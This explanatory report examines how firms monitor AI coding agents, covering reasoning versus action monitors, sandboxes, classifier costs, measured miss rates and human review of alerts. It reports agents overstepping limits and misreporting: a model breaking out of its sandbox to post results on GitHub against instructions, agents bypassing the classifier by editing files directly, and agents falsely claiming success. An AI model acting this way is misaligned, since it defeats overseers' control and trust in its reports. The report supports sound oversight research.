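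But the agent writes this text, and nothing ensures that it is complete or honest. Gizmodo reports that a 2025 paper, whose authors included several OpenAI researchers, described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) says that the company's model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, argues in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that accountability doesn't require access to a model's reasoning. He prefers an external record of each decision, showing which policy applied, what evidence the check used and what happened next. Such a record would show what an agent did and whether it had permission, but not a plan that the agent had written down and not yet carried out.

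Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. A check on actions can stop a model that hides its reasoning, and a monitor of reasoning can catch a model whose actions look harmless. It seems sensible to use the chain of thought to raise alarms but never to cancel them. Somebody should investigate if an agent writes that it intends to avoid a control, but its statement that a deletion is safe is weak evidence, because a mistaken or deceptive agent might write the same thing. Running the two monitors separately keeps the agent's arguments away from the monitor that approves actions.

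### Before the action or after it

A monitor that blocks actions has to review them while the agent waits. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve a command, so an agent would wait about 16 minutes in a session with 300 reviewed commands. That delay hardly matters in an overnight run, but a programmer working with the agent would notice it. A monitor that reviews an action afterwards can be slower and more thorough, and its review can include the action's outcome, but any harm may already have happened.

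Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that runs commands first and then gives the agent a summary of the changes, which the agent can undo. Of the 102 tasks with hidden destructive code, 35.3% still ended in harm. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the tasks, and 33 of those ended in harm. This is evidence against letting the agent that chose an action also review it. It is weaker evidence about review by an independent monitor, which YoloFS doesn't have.

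On SABER, YoloFS did slightly worse than no approval at all, with 21.2% of tasks ending in harm compared with 19.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that nobody can take back once the agent has sent them. The gap is about ten tasks in a single run, so it could be chance, but they are right that undoing a file change doesn't reverse a password leak.

When the monitor steps in should depend mostly on whether the operator can reverse the action. Assaraf recommends letting agents run read-only queries automatically within an approved scope, checking reversible changes more closely, and requiring human approval for irreversible ones. Running commands in a sandbox first makes more of them reversible, but only if their effects stay inside it. A monitor has to judge an email or a payment before it goes out.

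### Limits on permissions and network access

A firm could put less effort into judging actions and more into making harmful ones impossible. Assaraf says that a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, can describe a boundary but can't enforce it. He cites an agent that was supposed to stay inside a cybersecurity test. A configuration error gave it internet access, and it entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped. In his view, it needed network isolation, a list of permitted targets, credentials that worked only for the test, and an independent check before each action.

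OpenAI builds Codex largely on this principle. By default the agent has no network access, and the operating system confines it to a sandbox that usually covers only the current project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Auto-review runs only when the agent asks to do something outside the sandbox, and it receives the planned action and recent context. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to auto-review, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

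This gives the monitor far less to do than auto mode does. If the reviewer still gets too many harmless requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide advises adjusting the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. But Auto-review doesn't examine what happens inside the sandbox, so an agent could ruin the project there without making a request.

Srikumar and Nguyen accept that limits matter but reply that limits alone work only if someone can predict the failure, and that monitoring is meant to catch the failures nobody predicted. For example, an agent that answers customers' emails must be able to send email. A network rule can restrict it to the company's mail server but can't detect when it attaches the wrong customer's file.

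Limits can also fail against dangers that someone predicted. OpenAI had instructed its long-running model to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, and the sandbox was meant to block outside access. The model spent about an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox, then published the results on GitHub. A reviewer that examines only requests to leave the sandbox can't catch an agent that leaves without asking. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, which calls for other monitoring.

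The objection is right that limits should come first. They cost little to run and work the same way however persuasive the agent is, so an operator should remove every permission an agent doesn't need before using a model to judge how it uses the rest. In Claude Code, a firm can forbid an action with a rule that applies before the classifier runs. A user can also tell the agent not to upload anything, and the classifier will treat that as a reason to block. But when a conversation gets long, Claude Code shortens it and may drop the instruction. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

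### The cost of screening everything

Even with good limits, a busy firm still has many agent actions to check. The best public figures on cost come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like agent monitors, they must read everything to find something rare, though they don't judge agents' actions.

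Anthropic reports that the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and that the current one adds about 1%. The 1% is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, so it could differ for a model that costs more or less to run.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate checks on the user's input and the model's output with one classifier that reads both together, because some answers look harmless until one reads the question. This raised compute use by half. They then reduced it by screening all traffic with a classifier that needs less compute and passing only what it flagged to the combined classifier.

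If screening one exchange costs s, a full review costs r, and the screen passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

s + e × r.

In their system, the screen cost about a third as much as the review and passed on about 10% of cases to it. The average cost per case was therefore 0.33r + 0.10r = 0.43r, where r is the cost of one review, and screening made up 77% of it. Even if the screen had passed on nothing, the average would still have been about a third of r. The whole redesign made the system 5.4 times cheaper. The updated review classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, and staging for less than a factor of two.

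The larger saving came from screening with a linear probe, which adds very little computation because it reuses activations, the internal numbers a language model computes as it writes. The probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the text is harmful. With a probe as the screen, and a probe combined with a classifier for the full review, the system used about an eighth as much computation as the two-stage version without probes.

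These steps roughly account for the published figures. Raising 23.7% by half gives about 36%, and Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold total reduction from there, which leaves 0.9%. But a probe needs access to the model's activations. A firm that rents its agents' model through an online service usually doesn't have this access, so it would depend on the provider to run the probe. Anyone can use two ordinary models in stages, as auto mode does. Its fast stage sends a similar share of traffic to the second stage, 8.5% of harmless tool calls in Anthropic's test.

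Staging has a price in missed cases, because the full review never gets what the screen lets pass. If the screen misses a share m₁ of harmful actions, and the review misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the system as a whole misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂.

With hypothetical rates of 5% and 10%, that comes to 14.5%. An operator can lower m₁ by making the screen flag more traffic, which is why Anthropic tells its fast stage to err on the side of blocking. However, this also sends more harmless traffic to the expensive review.

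Monitoring agents thoroughly can still cost a lot. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra in its external deployment and acknowledges a "significant compute cost" without giving a figure. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that firms group their agents by risk, monitoring an agent that checks loan applications more heavily than one that summarises meeting notes. For that to work, firms have to judge risk by what an agent's account can access as well as by its job. If the agent that summarises meeting notes can also open the payroll folder, it belongs in the more heavily monitored group until someone removes that permission.

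## Measuring how often the monitor is right

A firm that has chosen a monitor for each group of agents still needs to know how much harm the monitor misses and how much harmless work it blocks. To find out, the firm defines harm, collects cases, labels each as harmful or harmless, runs the monitor on them, and reports both error rates with their uncertainty. The steps other than running the monitor are harder, and they affect the results so much that two competent tests of auto mode in spring 2026 produced miss rates of 17% and 81%.

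### Deciding what counts as harm

A definition of harm is useful if two people applying it to the same action usually agree. "Dangerous" is too vague for that. For the branch deletion, a better definition would list the branches the user's request covers and count deleting any other branch as harmful.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a stress test of auto mode, pairs each of its 128 prompts with a list of what the agent may change and what it must leave alone. A change to anything the agent must leave alone counts as harm, so nobody has to guess what the agent intended. For example, if the user writes "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent may cancel only jobs that have that ticket number, belong to that user and are in the right queue. But this rule treats cancelling a colleague's forgotten test job the same as stopping a job that customers depend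 on, so an operator may want to record severity too and report a miss rate for each level.

The operator also has to choose between counting actions and counting sessions. Suppose an agent makes ten harmful deletions in one session and the monitor blocks only the last. The miss rate is 90% if the operator counts actions, but zero if the operator counts sessions. Either can be the right measure, but readers can't interpret a miss rate without knowing which one was used.

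### Collecting the cases

Real incidents make the best harmful test cases, but they are scarce. Anthropic has 52 for auto mode, all from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Such a set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Those are probably harder for a monitor to detect too, so the measured miss rate is likely too low.

An operator can also use incidents that happened elsewhere. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) builds 69 tasks from published post-mortems, vulnerability reports, news stories and tool documentation. The tasks on destroying data, for example, are based on GitLab's deletion of its own production database in 2017. A program checks whether the agent stayed on the intended target and within scope. The tasks are meant to test agents, but an operator could also test a monitor by giving it the actions an agent takes on them.

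Test cases are easy to generate, and Anthropic produced 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside. These give a precise miss rate for the kinds of leak the generator produced, which may not be the kinds that occur in practice.

Harmless cases from ordinary traffic show how often the monitor will interrupt people, but most of them are easy to judge, so a good test also needs harmless cases that look suspicious. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides these by pairing a response that misbehaves with one that doesn't in each of its 1,505 tasks. A monitor that reacts to alarming subject matter will flag both responses and so be wrong about the harmless one.

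Some of the cases should be held out as a test that the monitor's builders never see. The 52 cases can't serve as that test, because Anthropic tuned the fast stage of its classifier on them and also tried rewriting the prompt to fix the remaining misses. A monitor tuned on a set of cases will usually do somewhat worse on new ones.

The test should also give the monitor exactly what it would read in service. If some harmful actions would never reach the monitor, the operator should keep them in the test and count them as misses, at least when reporting on the system as a whole. (An agent that tries to deceive the monitor needs separate test sets.)

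### Who decides the right answer

The most reliable labeller is a program that can look up the true outcome. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) applied one to 33,583 records of agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Because the tools were simulated, the program could recompute the correct result of a call and check whether the agent had used the right tool with the right values and reported the result truthfully.

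Three people also labelled 100 of these records, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The program could check 85 of the records and disagreed with the human majority on 18 of them. The recomputed results supported the program in 16 of those cases and the people in none, with two unclear. The people had all made the same mistakes because their reference texts described each task without giving its correct answer. High agreement between labellers is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

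Using a model as the labeller adds further problems. Across 17 combinations of model and prompt, Gurram found kappas between 0.21 and 0.72 against the human majority. In another experiment, Gurram inserted one wrong value into an agent's first tool call and compared the outcome with a clean run of the same task. The share of wrong answers rose by 22 percentage points when the program scored them, but by only 2.5 points, which could have been chance, when a panel of three language models did. A firm relying on that panel would have concluded that the fault hardly mattered. The models had the same unhelpful reference texts as the people, so better references might have narrowed the gap.

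The problem is worse if the labeller is closely related to the monitor. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tests Claude 5.5 models as code reviewers and uses models from the same family to classify their reviews. It acknowledges that language models can favour output like their own. If the monitor and the labeller fail to recognise the same harm, the labeller marks it as harmless, and the miss counts as a correct pass instead of adding to the miss rate.

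A model can be a reasonable labeller if the question is narrow enough. Ji and colleagues had Claude Opus compare each action with the list of permitted targets, which is much easier than judging harm from scratch. A person then independently labelled 50 of the 253 actions and agreed with Opus on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels lowers the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%, but those six come from the sample alone. If people disputed the same 12% of all 253 labels, there would be about 30 disputes, and even if every one turned a miss into a correct pass, the miss rate would still be 76%.

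### AutoMonitor-Bench

Yang and colleagues published the test in January 2026 as the first benchmark designed for monitors of this kind. Its 3,010 cases fall into three groups:

- Safety and permission violations (1,172 cases), such as answering a harmful request or writing insecure code.
- Sycophancy and bias (962), where a model gives up a correct answer because of a misleading hint. Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint.
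- Specification gaming (876), where a model exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the task. Two annotators had to agree on each case.

They gave these cases to 22 models, 12 proprietary and 10 open. Miss rates ran from below 10% to about 70%, and the models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54). They also compared two prompts, one asking only for a verdict and one asking the monitor to quote its evidence. Four of the models give a sense of the results:

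| Monitor | Verdict only: misses / false alarms | With quoted evidence: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% |

Adding the miss rate and the false alarm rate gives a quick check on figures like these. For a monitor that flags actions at random, the sum is always 100%. If it flags 30% of all actions, for example, it misses 70% of the harmful ones and raises false alarms on 30% of the rest. Gemini-2.5-Flash's sum is 51% with the plain prompt and 65% when it has to quote evidence, so the second prompt reduced misses mostly by making the model flag more actions, harmful or not. The same happened with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and only Qwen3-14B improved on both error rates.

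Training a monitor to detect one type of harm can similarly make it worse at detecting another. After Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on new examples of insecure code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. When they trained the model on examples of every kind, it still missed 70% of specification gaming. An operator who trains a monitor should therefore keep at least one type of harm out of the training data and test on it.

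These rates don't predict how well a monitor would do on a firm's agents. The cases are answers to questions, pieces of code and reasoning problems, not sessions in which an agent acts on live systems. Half the cases are misbehaviour, a far higher share than in normal use, and most of the models are now old. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models and prompts under the same conditions.

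### When an agent wrongly reports success

A monitor may also have to check whether an agent did what it claims. An airline's agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and compares two ways to detect it: language models acting as judges, and simple text detectors that learn which words or tool calls tend to accompany it.

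Advani reports the results as AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector gives each trajectory a score for how suspicious it looks. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on the base rate or the alarm threshold, but it can't replace the miss rate and false alarm rate at the threshold the firm will use.

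| | tau2-bench (customer service) | AppWorld (personal apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 9,876 | 1,879 |
| Task for the detector | Separate false from genuine success | Separate false success from admitted failure |
| Best language-model judge | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Simple text detector | 0.83 | 0.95 |

tau2-bench checks the database to determine whether each task succeeded. Agents failed 1,730 times and claimed success in 616 of those failures. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each, and no combination scored above 0.65. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, didn't help.

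Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident closing language as evidence. Three of them rated trajectories with phrases like "has been processed" as much more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure. An agent may use such phrases whether or not the action worked, so they don't help distinguish false success from real success. This supports Anthropic's decision not to show its classifier the agent's explanations. Advani's explanation is incomplete, however, because removing the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64.

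The AppWorld result is much weaker evidence against the judges than it appears. All 200 agents in that test had failed their tasks, but half claimed success and half admitted failure. The judges had to say whether each agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5, because its answers would have been the same for both groups. Advani instead explains the result by saying that the judges mistook long sequences of calls for finished work. The text detector had an easier job, since Advani trained it on the distinction that the test measured.

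The text detectors also have limits. One scored 0.94 on tau2-bench when Advani split the trajectories into training and test sets at random, but 0.83 when no task appeared in both sets. It scored 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. An operator should therefore test such a detector on tasks that are not in its training set, and expect to retrain it for each kind of work.

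A monitor that is often wrong can still help people decide what to look at first. When Advani let each method flag 10% of the trajectories, the text detector found 72% of the false successes, though about half of its flags were wrong. The best LLM judge found 13%. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models from that period, and newer models may do better.

### Auto mode's own figures

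Anthropic published these error rates for auto mode in March 2026:

| Test set | Measure | After the fast stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

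The 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52. With so few cases, luck has a large effect on the result, and an interval shows how large. For x misses in n cases, write r = x/n and z = 1.96. The 95% Wilson interval is

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For nine misses in 52, this comes to (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074, so the true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. With four times as many cases and the same share of misses, the interval would narrow to 13% to 23%. Even if a monitor catches every case in a test of n, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3/n, which is 6% for 52 cases.

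The synthetic set has a narrower interval, 4.4% to 7.3%, but an interval covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for generated leaks being easier to recognise than real ones. It also assumes that the cases are independent, but 20 near-identical commands from one session provide much less information than 20 from different sessions.

A language model may also give different verdicts on the same case, so it helps to run each case several times. Measuring accurately how often the verdict changes takes many runs. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 20 repeats could show only that the largest model changed its verdict less than about 16% of the time.

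The 0.4% false alarm rate on the 10,000 staff actions corresponds to about 40 blocked actions, and its interval is roughly 0.3% to 0.54%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the actions were harmless. If it assumed they were, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct.

### An independent stress test

Ji and colleagues, at universities in Hong Kong and Zurich, tested auto mode in April 2026 on four kinds of work that agents do for engineers. Their prompts varied in how explicit the request was, how many targets it might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out each prompt once, in a closed environment with simulated commands, and attempted 253 actions that would change something.

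| Task | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 | 17 | 6 | 51 |
| Delete stored files | 6 | 78 | 1 | 3 |
| Delete branches | 5 | 17 | 2 | 8 |
| Restart services | 1 | 3 | 13 | 27 |
| All | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The miss rate is 115 / (27 + 115) = 81.0%, and the false alarm rate is 22 / (22 + 89) = 19.8%. Ji and colleagues give an interval of 73.8% to 87.4% for the miss rate, allowing for similarity between actions from the same prompt. The two error rates add to just over 100%, so across the whole test auto mode did no better than a monitor that flags at random. It did clearly better on cancelling jobs, where it caught 47% of harmful actions and blocked 11% of harmless ones.

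Part of the reason is that many actions never reached the classifier. The test environment kept its lists of jobs, services and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the list directly, which auto mode doesn't check. This happened with 93 of the 253 actions, including 51 of the 142 harmful ones (35.9%). The classifier read the other 91 and missed 64 of them (70.3%). The formula for a two-stage monitor gives the overall miss rate, with the bypass in place of the screen:

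0.359 + 0.641 × 0.703 = 0.81.

Bypassing accounts for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between Anthropic's 17% and the 81%.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the two sets of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, often with similar names. The classifier might need the list of jobs and owners to tell whose job an agent is cancelling, but that list is never in its input. Anthropic's 52 cases are actions that a person had noticed and objected to, and many were presumably easier to recognise from the command alone.

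So each figure can be correct for the cases it was measured on. Ji and colleagues warn against applying the 81% to everyday use. The missing commands made file edits unusually common, and some blocked commands were counted more than once because the agent retried them piece by piece, which inflated the number of false alarms. But a firm whose agents manage shared clusters, where one wrong digit can cancel a colleague's work, shouldn't plan on 17% either, and needs a figure based on cases from its own systems.

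The test also needs to be repeated as the product changes. Since these tests, auto mode has become the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and Anthropic has expanded what the classifier reads.

### Estimating harm from the flags

An operator with both error rates can try to work out how much harm is really occurring. With m, f and p again standing for the miss rate, false alarm rate and base rate, the share of all actions that the monitor flags is

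q = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

Suppose a monitor has auto mode's published error rates, missing 17% of harmful actions and flagging 0.4% of harmless ones. If it flags 0.5% of a firm's actions, the share that are harmful is p = (0.5% − 0.4%) / (1 − 0.17 − 0.004), or about 0.12%. For a firm with 100,000 actions a day, that is about 120 harmful actions.

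The estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate is 0.5%, which is inside the interval above, the estimate falls to zero. If it is 0.3%, the estimate doubles to 0.24%. The miss rate matters much less, since any value from 9% to 30% gives an estimate between 0.11% and 0.14%. Both rates also have to hold for the firm's own traffic. In the stress test, 1 − m − f is almost exactly zero and the formula is useless, because a monitor that flags harmful and harmless actions equally often gives no information about how many are harmful.

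The estimate is even harder to make when harm is rare. If only 20 of the 100,000 daily actions are harmful, they add about 17 flags to 400 false alarms, and the number of false alarms can vary by chance by 40 in either direction from one day to the next. Averaging over many days smooths out that variation but doesn't correct an error in f. To know f to within 0.01 percentage points, the firm would need about 1.5 million correctly labelled harmless actions. Having people examine the 417 flagged actions takes far less work and also shows which ones were harmful.

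## Setting the alarm threshold and reviewing the alerts

People can look through 417 flagged actions a day, but about 400 of them will turn out to be harmless. The firm can change how many actions are flagged by moving the alarm threshold, the level of suspicion at which the monitor raises an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed harm. The best setting depends on how serious each kind of error is and how well people handle the alerts.

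### Why most alarms are false

With auto mode's published error rates and 20 harmful actions among 100,000, the firm gets

true alarms = 0.83 × 20 ≈ 17

false alarms = 0.004 × 99,980 ≈ 400

precision = 17 / 417 ≈ 4%.

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an analyst would read about 24 false alarms for each real one, because this firm has almost 5,000 harmless actions for every harmful one. If the firm used only the fast stage of auto mode's classifier, the queue would be about 20 times as long. The table assumes an analyst spends five minutes on each alert.

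| Per day | Both stages | Fast stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 16.6 | 18.7 |
| False alarms | 400 | 8,500 |
| Precision | 4% | 0.2% |
| Review time | 35 hours | 710 hours |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 will raise about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. This often surprises people because they consider the detector's accuracy but forget how rare intrusions are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

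Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness much more than the detection rate does. The same is true of the example firm's monitor. Catching all 20 harmful actions would raise its precision only from 4% to 4.8%. Cutting its false alarm rate by 90% instead would raise precision to 29%.

He also expected most operators to stop trusting a detector once half its alarms were false. He based this on research into power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had tested this in computer security.

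### Choosing the threshold

False alarms matter less when no person has to read them. When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the result is a single retry, according to Anthropic. An alert sent to an analyst takes a skilled person minutes to review. A firm that uses one model both to block actions and to alert people should therefore set a separate threshold for each.

Loosening a threshold is worthwhile as long as

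extra harmful actions stopped × cost of a miss > extra alerts × cost of an alert.

Suppose each alert costs the firm $10 in analysts' time, and analysts respond correctly to 90% of the real ones. Each day, switching from both stages to the fast stage alone adds about 8,100 alerts, which cost $81,000, and stops 1.9 more harmful actions. The switch saves money only if the average missed harmful action costs more than about $43,000. A leaked customer database could easily cost that much, but few deleted branches would. If the monitor blocks actions itself and each wrong block costs ten cents in computing and delay, the break-even point falls to about $390.

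The calculation has to use the alerts that the looser setting adds, because the average is misleading. With the fast stage alone, about one alert in 460 is real, but among the added alerts only about one in 3,900 is.

The threshold can also vary with the action. If the monitor gives a probability that an action is harmful, the firm should send an alert when that probability exceeds

cost of an alert / (share of real alerts handled correctly × cost of a miss).

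With the figures above, that is 0.22% for an action that could do $5,000 of damage and 0.0022% for one that could do $500,000. A language model's stated probabilities may be far off, so the firm would first have to check them against labelled cases.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, and most said that language models used in security should err on the side of false alarms. They reasoned that a person can check and discard a false alarm, while a missed attack may be very expensive. They are right about the costs, but they assume that somebody has time to check the alarms.

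If the firm's analysts have 20 hours a day for this work, they can review 240 alerts. Picking those at random from the queue of 417, they will see between nine and ten real alerts a day on average. With the queue of 8,517, they will see one every two days. A team this size would therefore find far less harm if it loosened the threshold and kept picking alerts at random.

### Sorting the queue

Analysts with too many alerts already choose which ones to review, though not always well. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, reports that they suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity label and rely too much on the scores their tools assign.

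*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tests a better way to sort alerts. The program scores each alert using simple facts, such as its severity, how many alerts the same machine raised within a minute, and how many different kinds that machine raised within an hour. The researchers tried it on eight sets of security alerts, choosing how to weight these facts for each set using the other seven.

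One set of 9,186 alerts contained 44 real ones. An analyst who read only the top 10% would have found 43 of them when sorting by the combined score, and about 29 when sorting by severity level alone. In another set, the top 10% contained 50 of the 51 real alerts when sorted by the combined score, and about eight when sorted by severity level.

If sorting worked as well at the example firm, the top tenth of the 417 alerts would contain about 16 of the 17 real ones. Reading those 42 alerts would take three and a half hours, compared with 35 hours for all 417, and nearly 40% of them would be real. The top tenth of the longer queue would contain about 18 real alerts but take 71 hours to read.

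There are good reasons to expect less. The most useful signal in these tests was several different kinds of alert from one machine within an hour. An intruder who breaks in and moves around produces such a group of alerts, but an agent that deletes the wrong branch may issue one command and raise one alert. The classifier's reasoning stage has already cleared most of the easy false alarms, so the 400 that remain are probably harder to tell from real ones. Only one of the eight sets contains ordinary activity from a real company, and the others come from test networks with simulated users.

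Sorting can also add to the detection lag. The best version of the score uses later alerts as well as earlier ones, so an analyst has to wait half an hour or more for it. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, close to the 0.72 from sorting by severity level alone. Waiting before responding is an old idea in this field. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analysed waiting policies because acting on every alarm costs too much when most are false. Waiting suits actions that the firm can undo. For agents, a firm might do better to sort alerts by the probability of harm multiplied by the possible damage, which puts a doubtful payment above a doubtful file edit even if each is the only alert from its session.

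### How well people catch dangerous commands

Everything so far assumes that a person who looks at a harmful action will recognise it. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is, by itself, little evidence of whether reviewers do, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.98% of the prompts if harm were as rare among them as it is at the example firm.

A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it. Anthropic did this in a study published in August 2026, using 1,053 professional testers hired by a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but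 not on what.

The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how many commands only one side caught, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
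|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a human check to auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The testers and auto mode seem to have had trouble with the same commands, so a human check would have added less than the testers' overall catch rate would suggest.

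Anthropic was testing its own product while preparing to make it the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad approval. Each saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether a few people were reliably careful or everyone was careful occasionally. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, and the study doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused.

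Fatigue may not explain all of the decline over a session either. Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned session lengths at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Approving each command would be a strong safeguard only if people were several times more careful with their own projects than the testers were.

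Anthropic's data from live use point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Anthropic used a model to review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

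The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Closer attention to plans may not explain the whole gap, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste. But the gap does suggest that it's better to ask people about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

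### Reviewing an AI's verdict

An analyst who reads alerts has an advantage over those testers, because every alert comes with a reason for suspicion. But that reason is an AI's opinion, and the analyst may adopt it without question. The practitioners who spoke to Thurner and colleagues rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks from language models. One manager said that when the tool works well, someone skips a review, then skips it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody chose to give it. A security chief said of the change in errors, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. The interviews can't establish how often this happens or how much harm results, and Thurner and colleagues call for experiments to measure both.

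Some evidence from real work comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, in which Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant for a university's security team. The assistant investigates an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation, and an analyst then decides what to file. The researchers compared the assistant's drafts with the final reports for 108 tickets.

The analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of tickets but kept its verdict in only 67%, so they weren't simply approving what it wrote. Most of their changes made the verdict less serious. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant called uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. In all seven tickets where the analyst and the assistant flatly disagreed, the assistant had called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign.

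Much of this was probably good judgement. Fifteen of those 26 alerts concerned a kind of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students at the university often set these up, but the assistant didn't have that information. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, though, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have noticed a harmful alert that the assistant called benign. Only six analysts took part, they chose which tickets to use the assistant on, and its developers ran the study.

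How the AI presents its findings seems to matter. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people the AI's judgement helped most when it was correct and did most harm when it was wrong, leaving no overall gain. Showing only search results and the evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right, with no significant loss when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a milder version of the problem. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

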